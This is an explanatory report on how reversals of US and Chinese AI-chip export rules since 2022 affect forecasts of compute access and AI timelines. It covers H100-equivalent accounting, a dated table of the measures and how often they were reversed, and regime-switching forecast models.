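# How export policy reversals affect forecasts of compute access and AI timelines

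## Compute, export rules and AI timelines: the basic concepts

The United States and several of its allies restrict sales of the specialised chips that modern artificial intelligence runs on. The US government first applied these export controls broadly to AI chips bound for China in October 2022. It has since tightened and loosened them, and has reversed some of its own measures within months.

Two kinds of forecast depend on export rules. Compute forecasts estimate how much computing power will be available to train, run and experiment with AI models, for example in China, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates two years from now. Timeline forecasts estimate when AI models, worldwide or in one country, will reach a given level of ability. Both are harder to make when a government may change the rules during the forecast period, and harder still when it may then reverse the change. A reversal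 here means a policy change that undoes most of the practical effect of an earlier one.

### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, while Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design their own. Most of these companies outsource manufacturing. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that every leading AI chip needs, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. So a government can limit the supply of AI chips without restricting the chips themselves, and the US and its allies also control exports of chipmaking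 machines and memory.

Developers use compute to train models, run them and test new methods. Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers using a vast body of data, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model (inference) requires computation for every answer, so a company with few chips can serve few customers, however good its model is. A laboratory short of compute can also test fewer ideas. All three uses compete for the same hardware. Epoch AI found that chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which it had breakdowns.

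### Counting in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ so much in power that simply counting them is a poor way to measure compute. Forecasters therefore convert the counts to H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of shipments, calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. (An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a format now common for both training and inference.) Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

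A conversion that matters more for China involves the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within the limits that the US government set in late 2023. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic power. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in an estimate of China's total compute, puts Chinese purchases at 1,495,352 H20s up to April 2025. With the ratio to four decimal places, the sum is:

1,495,352 chips × 0.1496 ≈ 223,700 H100e

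ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 223,658 H100e for the one and a half million H20s, and the difference is due to rounding. Some recent estimates use Nvidia's newer B300 as the unit. One B300-equivalent (B300e) is about 3.8 H100e, so the same H20s come to roughly 59,000 B300e. A report that a country has bought "a million AI chips" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which chips they are.

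The unit has weaknesses because it is based on a single chip specification. The H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, which matters a great deal in inference. ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving users, even though it scores 0.15. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports a similar gap worldwide, with capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) growing 4.6 times in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

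For some chips, even the specification is in doubt. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) found that published figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B imply between 560 and 800 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The H100 performs roughly 1,980 trillion, so one 910B equals 0.28 to 0.40 H100e. The high estimate is over 40% above the low one, and uncertainty about how many chips Huawei made adds to this. H100e is still the default measure because it is available for nearly every chip.

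### Stock, flow and the channels of supply

A country's compute stock is the chips it already has, and its compute flow is the chips it adds in a given period. Export rules act almost entirely on the flow, because a ban on sales does not remove chips already installed in data centres.

A country that stops adding chips loses its share of the world's compute faster when the world's stock grows quickly. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held steady, the last twelve months of sales would make up 60% of all the compute ever sold, and the last two years 84%. A country that added no chips for a year would keep every chip it owned but lose 60% of its share of the world total.

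The stock changes from year to year according to an accounting identity, with every term in H100e:

next year's stock = this year's stock − retired chips + legal imports + domestic production + chips made abroad for a domestic designer + smuggled chips

Legal imports are finished chips that enter the country under a licence or don't need one. Domestic production means chips made in factories inside the country. Smuggled chips enter in breach of export rules. Diversion is the point where they leave the lawful supply chain, such as when a distributor in a third country secretly ships them on.

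Chips made abroad for a domestic designer need their own term. Huawei designs its Ascend chips in China, but You and colleagues note that until controls tightened, it relied on TSMC for the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and on imported HBM. An analyst who counts those chips as domestic production will overestimate how many chips Chinese factories can make once the foreign dies run out. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei made 200,000 Ascends in 2025, while You and colleagues estimated about 800,000. They suspect that the department may have counted only chips made wholly inside China.

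Stockpiling means buying more than is currently needed because buyers expect a restriction. It adds no term to the identity because it moves legal imports from a later year to an earlier one. Stockpiled dies, memory and machines add no compute until they are used to make chips.

Estimators omit chip retirement more often than any other term. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips explicitly, and ChinaTalk's total still counts chips that have burned out. This has little effect on world totals, because at 2.5-fold annual growth chips more than four years old make up under 3% of the total. It can cause a larger error for a country whose imports have shrunk, because old chips make up a larger share of its total. Estimates can also include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, and some of those wait a good while for a building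 and a power supply.

The identity excludes rented compute. Through remote access, a Chinese company can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing them. Those chips are part of Malaysia's stock, so adding them to China's as well would count them twice in any world total. Access to rented chips can also end with a contract or a new rule, whereas chips already in China stay there. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e for China includes rented compute, and without it the figure is about 1.8 million. For estimating when AI capabilities will arrive, the compute that developers can use matters more than the compute they own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also distinguishes between the two. Forecasters therefore need both figures, reported separately.

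### How an export control works

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export rules. A rule describes a class of products by measurable thresholds. Exporters need an export licence, meaning government permission, to ship products in that class to certain places or buyers.

The main threshold for AI chips is set in total processing performance (TPP), which Epoch AI defines as peak operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the number format. An H100's TPP is about 15,800 in the units the rules use (trillions of operations per second, times eight bits). TPP and H100e measure nearly the same thing, so one converts easily into the other. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the H100 and its successor the H200, which has more memory but equal processing power, exceed the TPP licensing thresholds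 almost tenfold.

US export rules for advanced chips depend on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. The rules place countries under US arms embargoes, including China, in Country Group D:5. A law-firm note, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), explains that exporters need a licence to sell these chips to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, even when the companies operate elsewhere. For example, an exporter needs a licence to sell them to a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore.

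How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse applications by default, which for most commercial purposes is effectively a ban. Under case-by-case review there is no default, and the volume of exports depends on how many applications officials approve and how fast. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved US exports of the H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It covers chips with limited memory bandwidth and a TPP below 21,000, or about 1.3 H100e. A B300, with a TPP of around 60,000, is far above that limit.

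The exporter must also have an independent American laboratory test the chips, and orders from US customers must not be delayed. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. Forecasters can use that last condition as an upper limit on legal shipments, even if officials approve every application. The rule also left an oddity in place, because a Chinese company requesting H200s in Shanghai got case-by-case review while the same company requesting them in Singapore faced a presumption of denial.

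Thresholds can apply to the use of chips too. Since November 2026, sellers have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is about 760 H100s.

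### Rules, letters and announcements

News reports tend to call all of these "policy", and a forecaster has to keep them apart.

A published rule appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and binds everyone. It can take effect with almost no warning, because the law exempts BIS export rules from the usual advance notice, public comment and delay. The H200 rule took effect the day it was published. The remote-access rule took effect four days after the press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS invited comments on that rule only once it was in force.

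BIS can also write to a single company and tell it that a named product now needs a licence. Such a letter binds only its recipient, and the public usually learns of it when the company tells its investors. Something similar happened with Nvidia's H20. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the government halted H20 sales in April 2025 and three months later assured Nvidia that it could resume them. Neither step was a published rule, so someone who tracked only the Federal Register would have missed both.

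An announcement states what a government intends to do, and the time before the law changes varies widely. President Trump said on 8 December 2025 that H200s could go to approved Chinese customers, and the rule took effect 38 days later. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued that January. BIS formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). During those eighteen months, exporters were unsure whether an older requirement on Chinese-owned companies abroad, which the Diffusion Rule had absorbed, still applied. BIS eventually issued guidance confirming that it did.

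### The other parties to a sale

An American export licence permits a sale, but the seller and the buyer's government must also want it to go ahead. China issues its own import licences, and *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that Beijing can approve imports selectively or tie them to purchases of Chinese chips. In July 2026, six months after the H200 rule, the head of BIS told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the chip to China, as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deliveries picked up in August, with China licensing them case by case. The American allowance was apparently up to 100,000 chips per buyer, but most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China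 under case-by-case import licenses*.

Sellers also set their own limits. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026), published ten days before the American remote-access rule took effect, reported that Nvidia had imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its chips abroad. The legal maximum is therefore an upper bound on lawful deliveries, which are sometimes far lower.

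### AI timelines and conditional forecasts

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI, in general or in one country, reaches a stated capability. For example, a timeline might give a 10% chance that AI can do a specific, checkable task by 2028, a 50% chance by 2031 and a 90% chance by 2045 (the numbers are illustrative). "Human-level AI by 2030" is not a timeline because it includes no probabilities or testable capability.

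Export rules can change AI timelines by changing how fast a country adds compute. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country starts 2027 with a stock of 2 million H100e, and that its developers will reach some capability when the stock hits 3 million. If foreign companies may keep selling to it, the country adds 1 million H100e a year and reaches that capability at the start of 2028. If export rules end those sales at the start of 2027, it adds only 500,000 a year, from its own factories and from smugglers, and reaches the capability at the start of 2029.

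Sales are open today, so a forecaster who assumes they will stay open predicts arrival at the start of 2028. This is a conditional forecast, meaning that it holds only if a particular policy stays in force, but here the policy is left unstated. If we assume, for illustration, a 30% chance that sales close immediately, the forecast becomes a 70% chance of arrival at the start of 2028 and a 30% chance of arrival a year later. Averaging the two gives April 2028, when the country arrives in neither case, so it is better to report both outcomes with their probabilities. A closure in mid-2027 would put arrival in mid-2028, or slightly earlier if buyers expected the closure and stockpiled.

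Published forecasts sometimes state their conditions, but later events may not clearly meet them. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* calculated that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink the American advantage in compute to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending partly on Chinese demand. The US government then allowed H200 sales, but with a volume cap and a list of required certifications, and six months later hardly any chips had reached China. Sales were open on paper during those months, but IFP's condition of unrestricted exports was never met.

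## Recording rule changes and reversals since 2022

The opening of H200 sales to China can be dated to the announcement in December 2025, the rule in January 2026 or the deliveries in August 2026. These dates span eight months, so a forecaster's choice among them changes how fast American policy appears to move. Closures and reversals raise the same difficulty. Forecasters therefore need a dated list of events that records announcement, legal effect and practical effect separately.

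### A scheme for coding events

Global Trade Alert, a database of governments' trade measures, provides a template for recording these rule changes. Its entry for the first American restriction on AI chips, *Government restricts the export of NVIDIA chips to China and Russia*, has separate fields for the measure's start date, its end date, the firms it covers and whether the government announced it as temporary. The database also records the announcement date and classifies each measure as harmful to trade or liberalising.

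The template has no field for what sellers stopped or started shipping, which matters most for compute forecasts. It also needs separate end dates for when a government announces that it is dropping a rule and when it repeals the text, since the repeal may come long after the announcement. Buyers may receive no chips after either step.

For forecasting compute, an event is a government action that changes, or would change, foreign buyers' access to AI chips, HBM or rented computing power. Measures that concern only chipmaking machines or design software don't count. Rules that BIS releases together count as one event. A suspension counts as a reversal, but the forecaster also records the date it expires. A partial easing doesn't count as a reversal.

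Dates should come from official documents because secondary sources sometimes get them wrong. The government told Nvidia about the first restriction on 26 August 2022. The text in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) shows that Nvidia disclosed it in a filing on 31 August, so the restriction was in force for five days before the public knew. Global Trade Alert gives 26 August as the date of Nvidia's announcement. For the October 2023 chip rule, the National Law Review gives 16 November as the effective date, while the official record of the companion rule on chipmaking machines gives 17 November.

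Official documents also contain date errors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) dates one rule to 20 September 2025 in its background section but to 30 September a few paragraphs earlier. The Bureau's original suspension notice (2025) confirms 30 September. The ten-day error matters more than it would for most rules because this one lasted only six weeks.

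### Washington's measures

Coded this way, the American measures run as follows.

| Announced | Measure | Legal effect | Practical effect | Direction | What came after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Aug 2022 | Letters to Nvidia and AMD on their best AI chips for China and Russia | 26 Aug 2022 (Nvidia) | Nvidia loses the Chinese market for the A100 and H100 | Tighter | Still stands; a broader rule followed in October |
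| 7 Oct 2022 | First broad rule on AI chips and chipmaking | October 2022 | Nvidia sells China the weaker A800 and H800 instead | Tighter | Still stands, softened for H200-class chips in 2026 |
| July 2023 (private letter) | Licences for some A100s and H100s, including some bound for the Middle East | July 2023 | Those buyers need licences; effect on volume unclear | Tighter | Still stands; the October 2023 rule went further |
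| 17 Oct 2023 | Rule with new chip thresholds and more countries | 17 Nov 2023 | A800 and H800 sales end; Nvidia designs the H20 | Tighter | Still stands |
| 2 Dec 2024 | Rule on HBM, chipmaking machines and foreign-made products | 2 Dec 2024 | China finds HBM harder to buy | Tighter | Still stands |
| 13 Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Most duties due 15 May 2025 | None, because BIS never enforced it | Tighter | BIS announced its withdrawal in mid-May 2025 and rescinded it on 19 Nov 2026 |
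| 15 Jan 2025 | Due-diligence rule for chip foundries | January 2025 | Closer checks on who orders advanced chips | Tighter | BIS postponed a deadline in April 2026 and tightened the rule that November |
| Mid-April 2025 | Letter to Nvidia on the H20 | 9 Apr 2025 | H20 shipments to China stop | Tighter | Washington agreed to resume sales by 15 July 2025 and issued licences from August |
| 29 Sept 2025 | Affiliates Rule | 29 Sept 2025 | Subsidiaries of blacklisted companies need licences | Tighter | BIS suspended it on 10 Nov 2025 and later extended the suspension to 10 Jan 2027 |
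| 8 Dec 2025 | Permission for H200 sales to China | 15 Jan 2026 | Minimal exports until August 2026 | Looser | Still stands |
| 5 March 2026 (press leak) | Draft worldwide licensing rule for AI chips | None | Chipmakers' shares dip | Tighter | The government withdrew it by 13 March |
| 15 Nov 2026 | Remote-access rule, with new licence requirements for five countries | 19 Nov 2026 | Too early to observe | Tighter | Still stands |

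A rule can take effect before it is published. The Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, took effect three days before it appeared in the Federal Register.

Some rows took judgement because the government had eased only part of a restriction. In August 2022 it eased its letter within days, Tom's Hardware reported, by letting Nvidia continue developing the H100 and supporting American users of the A100 until March 2023. Nvidia's Chinese customers still needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how chip foundries must vet their customers. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) similarly moved one of its deadlines from 13 April to a later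 date, while the vetting continued.

### The reversals, case by case

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before the Biden administration left office. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, or with the rest until 15 January 2026. BIS announced the withdrawal in the week of the first deadline, four months after publication. The text stayed on the books for 22 months, until the remote-access rule of November 2026, in which BIS noted that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

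H20 sales barely recovered after the US reversed its ban on exporting the chip to China. MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025) reports Nvidia's disclosure that the government told it of the licence requirement on 9 April and, on 14 April, that the requirement would apply indefinitely. On 15 July, 92 days later, Nvidia announced that it could sell again. Nvidia (2025) reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion of H20 orders in the quarter of the ban. The US government granted licences from August and expected 15% or more of the revenue in return, but never put this into a regulation. Sales under those licences came to about $60 million, compared with $4.6 billion in the ten weeks before the ban.

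The Affiliates Rule extended the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The US suspended the rule for one year after it had been in force for 42 days. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) connects the suspension to the meeting of Presidents Trump and Xi in Busan, South Korea. In exchange, China agreed to suspend the rare earth export controls it had announced on 9 October.

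Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted. On the last possible day, BIS extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027. It also kept the public comments on the original rule for future rulemaking, which suggests that it has not abandoned the rule. For a forecaster, recording the rule as suspended is therefore more accurate than recording it as repealed.

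The March 2026 draft never became law. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) retells the press accounts. The draft would have sorted chip purchases worldwide into tiers by size, with the lightest treatment for orders below 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and demands on the buyer's government for orders above 200,000. Bloomberg reported it on 5 March, and a White House official told Axios that it "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls". On 13 March the website of the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews draft rules, showed that the government had withdrawn it. Eight months later BIS imposed new licence requirements on five countries. The withdrawal could count as a delay rather than a reversal if enough of the draft survived in those requirements, but the overlap looks too small to treat the two as one measure.

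The H200 permission is the hardest case, and it is better coded as "looser", without a reversal. An H100 falls below the January 2026 limits on processing power and memory bandwidth, so BIS now reviews case by case a chip that it first restricted in August 2022. This resembles a reversal, but exporters still need a licence, and Nvidia's newer chips remain out of reach. Nvidia's $130 billion outlook for the next quarter also assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's November filing.

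### Beijing's side

China's restrictions on imported chips are harder to date, because officials rarely publish them.

| Date | Measure | Legal effect | Practical effect | Direction | What came after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Officials publicly question whether the H20 has built-in vulnerabilities | No published rule | Buyers hold back | Tighter | No formal withdrawal |
| Early 2026 | Selective approval of foreign chip imports | No published rule | Few H200s arrive | Tighter | Case-by-case import licences, with more deliveries from August 2026 |
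| October 2026 | Draft controls on exports of AI technology | Final version pending | None on chips entering China | Tighter | Still a draft |

IST cites reports that Beijing made some import approvals conditional on buying Chinese chips in a 70:30 ratio. Nobody outside the process can say which day such a condition began or whether it applied to every buyer, so these measures belong in the list but not in the counts below. The counts therefore omit measures that explain much of the gap between what Washington permitted and what Chinese companies received.

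### Counting events and reversals

The US government took 18 export policy actions between 26 August 2022 and 5 December 2026. Twelve are the measures listed above, and six are later changes to them: withdrawing the Diffusion Rule, allowing H20 exports again, suspending the Affiliates Rule, extending that suspension, withdrawing the March draft, and postponing the foundry deadline.

| Year | Tighter | Looser | All moves | Rules published in the Federal Register |
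|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (from 26 August) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2025 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 2026 (to 5 December) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 18 | 11 |

The pace roughly tripled after 2024:

August 2022 to December 2024: 5 moves ÷ 2.35 years ≈ 2.1 a year

January 2025 to 5 December 2026: 13 moves ÷ 1.93 years ≈ 6.7 a year

All five of the earlier moves tightened the controls, while seven of the thirteen later ones loosened them.

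The share of restrictions that Washington reversed depends heavily on what counts as a restriction.

| What counts | Restrictions | Reversed | Share | Days to reversal | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything announced, disclosed or leaked | 11 | 4 | 36% | 8, 33, 97, about 120 | 65 |
| Rules published in the Federal Register | 7 | 2 | 29% | 42, 673 | 358 |
| Restrictions that applied to real shipments | 9 | 1 | 11% | 42 | 42 |

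On the first line, the draft lasted 8 days. The Affiliates Rule lasted 33 days, until the White House promised to suspend it in a fact sheet of 1 November 2025. The H20 ban lasted 97 days and the Diffusion Rule about 120. The median of the four is (33 + 97) ÷ 2 = 65 days.

The second line excludes the draft and all the private letters, including the H20 ban. The Diffusion Rule's duration rises from four months to 673 days because BIS took that long to repeal it. The median of 358 days is the midpoint between two unrelated cases, although no rule lasted close to a year.

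The third line leaves out the draft and the Diffusion Rule, neither of which ever applied to anyone. It also treats the H20 ban as unreversed, because sales after the ban came to about 1% of sales before it. That leaves the Affiliates Rule as the only reversal. A compute forecast could reasonably exclude that too, making the count zero out of eight, because exporters already needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China.

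Smaller coding choices also change the results. If the H200 permission counts as a reversal of the August 2022 letters, the first line becomes 5 of 11, or 45%, and the median rises from 65 days to 97. Wu's *H20 Back in the Chinese Market* describes Washington relaxing its curbs on chip-design software in July 2025, the same month the H20 returned. Counting those curbs would give 5 of 12, or 42%.

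The first line is the right one for forecasting how often headlines will change. Forecasts of chip deliveries should start from the third, which suggests that permission to sell has so far restored very little supply.

### How far the counts can be trusted

Four of the 11 restrictions were reversed. Even if the restrictions were independent draws from a stable process, a sample this small would be compatible with a true reversal rate anywhere from 15% to 65% (a 95% interval by Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples). The real uncertainty is wider because the restrictions are not independent.

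The process also changed with the government. The Biden administration issued seven of the eleven restrictions and reversed none of them. Its successor undid one, the Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration has issued or drafted four and has itself reversed three:

Biden-era restrictions: 1 ÷ 7 ≈ 14%

Trump-era restrictions: 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

The second figure is more useful for forecasting 2027, though it rests on four cases. Forecasts for 2030 have to allow for a different president, and the pooled 36% does not match the rate under either government.

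Rule changes also cluster: three of the seven Biden-era restrictions came in the 44 days ending 15 January 2025, near the end of the administration's term. The first letters came after China responded to Nancy Pelosi's August 2022 visit to Taiwan with military exercises. A former official told The Wire China, a news magazine, that the controls were already well under way but that the exercises made them more urgent. Wu interprets the H20's return as one half of a trade with Beijing over rare earths, after talks in June 2025.

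The clearest cluster of entries formed around the Affiliates Rule. On 9 November 2026, the day the American extension appeared, Beijing likewise gave 16 US entities two more months of relief from its own export controls, as Xinhua reported in *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that both governments' extensions followed a video call on Friday 6 November. BIS had filed its extension the day before, so the call may only have confirmed what officials had already settled. Either way, one negotiation produced several entries, and a forecaster who treats them as independent evidence will be overconfident.

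Recent rules have had little time to be reversed. On 5 December 2026 the remote-access rule was 16 days old, and three of the four reversals took longer than that. Leaving it out of the first line gives a reversal rate of 4 in 10, or 40%. Washington has not yet reversed any of the seven loosening moves, but the oldest dates only from May 2025.

The list misses some changes, which makes export policy look more stable than it was in practice. It includes a letter to a single company only if the company discloses it. It also misses cases where officials tighten controls by doing nothing. In 2025, The Wire China reported that licence approvals had stopped, with tens of thousands of applications stuck, although no rule had changed.

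A few future dates are already known, however. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on 10 January 2027, and China's suspension for the 16 entities ends within a day or so of that. China's pause on its strictest controls on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States ends on 27 January, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Data centres that were already renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies when the remote-access rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February, to obtain a licence.

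## Assigning probabilities to future rules

The last known date is in mid-February 2027, but most compute forecasts look one to three years ahead. Forecasters can handle rules that nobody has drafted yet in four ways: carry today's rule forward, write scenarios without assigning them probabilities, combine the scenarios into a mixture distribution weighted by probability, or model policy as switching between states.

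Assuming today's rule will stay in place works over short periods. If a policy lasts nine months on average and can end at any time, it has an 89% chance of surviving the next month but only a 26% chance of surviving the next year.

Unweighted scenarios describe several possible futures without assigning them probabilities. They suit readers who control the policy, because an official deciding whether to license a chip needs to know what would follow from each choice and doesn't need an outsider's guess about the decision. A cloud company planning a data centre does need the probabilities, because it doesn't control the rules.

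A mixture distribution supplies them. The forecaster gives each policy state a probability (w) and its own distribution of compute (f), then adds them up:

forecast = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

Assigning a probability to each scenario directly suits a forecast that depends on one main decision, such as whether the Affiliates Rule returns in January. One forecast of China's H200 imports split its probability 70/20/10 across three scenarios. If a government may stop, resume and stop sales again before the forecast ends, a switching model is better because it derives the weights from how often policy changes.

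### Why extrapolation fails after a break

*Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) calls location shifts the "key culprit" when economic forecasts fail badly. A location shift is a sudden change in the average level of the quantity being forecast. If a country's chip imports become more erratic around the same average, forecasts get less accurate but are too high about as often as too low. After a location shift, forecasts are all too high or all too low until the forecaster changes the model.

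An export ban is a nearly pure location shift. The April 2025 ban cut H20 sales to China to almost nothing. In an invented example, imports drop from 100,000 H100e a month to zero, and a forecaster predicts each month's imports as the average of the previous twelve months. The forecast is 100,000 for the first month of the ban, 92,000 for the second and 50,000 for the seventh. It reaches zero only in the thirteenth month, by which time the government may have lifted the ban.

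Clements and Hendry show that any model that assumes values return to a long-run average will produce a run of biased forecasts after such a shift, because it keeps predicting a return to the old level. Forecasts that assume next month will match this month recover much faster. They still don't predict the break itself, and a forecast for a whole year has to allow for breaks that haven't happened yet.

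In *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, Hamilton (2016) treats breaks as recurring events with their own probabilities. His main example is the American economy, which grows by about 4.5% a year in expansions and shrinks in recessions. An expansion continues into the next quarter 95% of the time, so expansions last 20 quarters on average. He forecasts growth by averaging the two states' growth rates, weighted by the probability of each state. When the data clearly indicate an expansion, the near-term forecast is close to the expansion's growth rate, and forecasts further ahead move towards the long-run average.

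Hamilton objects to modelling a break as a single event on a fixed date, because that assumes people either knew about the change years ahead or were certain that nothing would ever change. Chip buyers stockpile because they think a ban is possible, so neither assumption fits them.

### A two-state model

The simplest switching model has two policy states, "sales open" and "sales closed". Let h be the monthly rate at which open sales close and k the monthly rate at which closed sales reopen. These are hazard rates, so an open state lasts 1/h months on average. If P is the probability that sales are open, it changes over time according to

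dP/dt = −hP + k(1 − P)

The two terms cancel when P equals k/(h + k). With s = h + k and p = k/s, p is the share of time that sales are open in the long run. If sales are open today, the probability that they are open t months from now is

P(t) = p + (1 − p)e^(−st)

Deliveries over a period depend on how much of it sales are open, so the forecaster averages this over T months:

expected open share, starting open = p + (1 − p)(1 − e^(−sT))/(sT)

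expected open share, starting closed = p − p(1 − e^(−sT))/(sT)

Take h = k = 1/9, an illustrative rate at which each state lasts nine months on average. Then s = 2/9, p = 0.5 and, over a year, sT ≈ 2.667:

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.069)/2.667 ≈ 67%

Starting closed, the answer is about 33%. The same rates give these results for other horizons:

| Horizon | Open share, starting open | Open share, starting closed | Chance that the starting state lasts throughout |
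|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 86% | 14% | 72% |
| 12 months | 67% | 33% | 26% |
| 36 months | 56% | 44% | 2% |

Today's rule matters a great deal for a forecast of the next quarter and very little for one of the next three years.

To turn shares into chips, suppose that a country imports 50,000 H100e a month when sales are open and 5,000 when they are closed. If sales start open, the expected total for the year is 12 × (0.67 × 50,000 + 0.33 × 5,000), or about 424,000 H100e using unrounded shares. Assuming that sales stay open all year would give 600,000. If sales start closed, the model gives about 236,000, compared with 60,000 if they are assumed to stay closed.

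The 67% is an average. Sales stay open all year in 26% of years and are open about 56% of the time in the rest. A forecaster who needs the whole distribution can simulate thousands of years with the same two rates.

The rates are the weak point, because the record since 2022, in which Washington reversed four of eleven announced restrictions, is too small to estimate them precisely. The one-year result isn't very sensitive to the overall pace of policy change. If both rates double, the open share falls from 67% to 59%, and if both halve, it rises to 78%. The ratio of the closing rate to the reopening rate matters more, especially over long horizons. If closed sales take 36 months to reopen instead of nine, the first-year share also falls to 59%, but the long-run share falls from 50% to 20%.

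The probability of a reversal can also change while a policy is in force. *Trade War and Peace* (Alessandria, Khan and colleagues, 2024) models US tariffs on China as switching between normal tariffs, the trade-war tariffs of 2018 and a much higher schedule dating from 1930. It infers what exporters expected from how strongly imports of each product responded to the tariffs it faced or might face. In the first two years of the trade war, the implied chance of a return to normal tariffs within a year was over 70%. By 2023, after President Biden had kept the tariffs, it was 26%.

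Those annual chances convert to monthly reopening rates of about 0.10 and 0.025. With h still at 1/9, a forecaster who starts with sales closed would expect them to be open for 30% of the next year at the higher rate and 9% at the lower one. A ban that a second president has kept should have a lower reopening rate than a new one, although the estimates concern tariffs rather than chip controls and measure beliefs, which can be wrong.

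Hamilton describes models whose switching rates depend on outside conditions, which for export controls could include an election or a summit. He warns against using them on short records, because the United States had only 11 recessions after the Second World War and a model with many parameters would fit chance features of those recessions. The export-control record has even fewer events, enough to estimate about two constant switching rates, with separate probabilities for known decision dates.

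### Three consents

The word "open" needs defining before anyone can estimate how long sales stay open, because a sale needs the consent of the seller and the importing government as well as an export licence. The H200's first year shows how far the three can diverge:

| Period in 2026 | Washington | Beijing | Nvidia | H200s reaching China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January to July | Reviews licences case by case | Holds back most imports | Willing to sell | Very few |
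| August to October | Licences stand | Allows some imports | Ships | Most of the year's deliveries |
| From mid-November | Licences stand | Holds back large-scale imports | Stops shipping | None planned |

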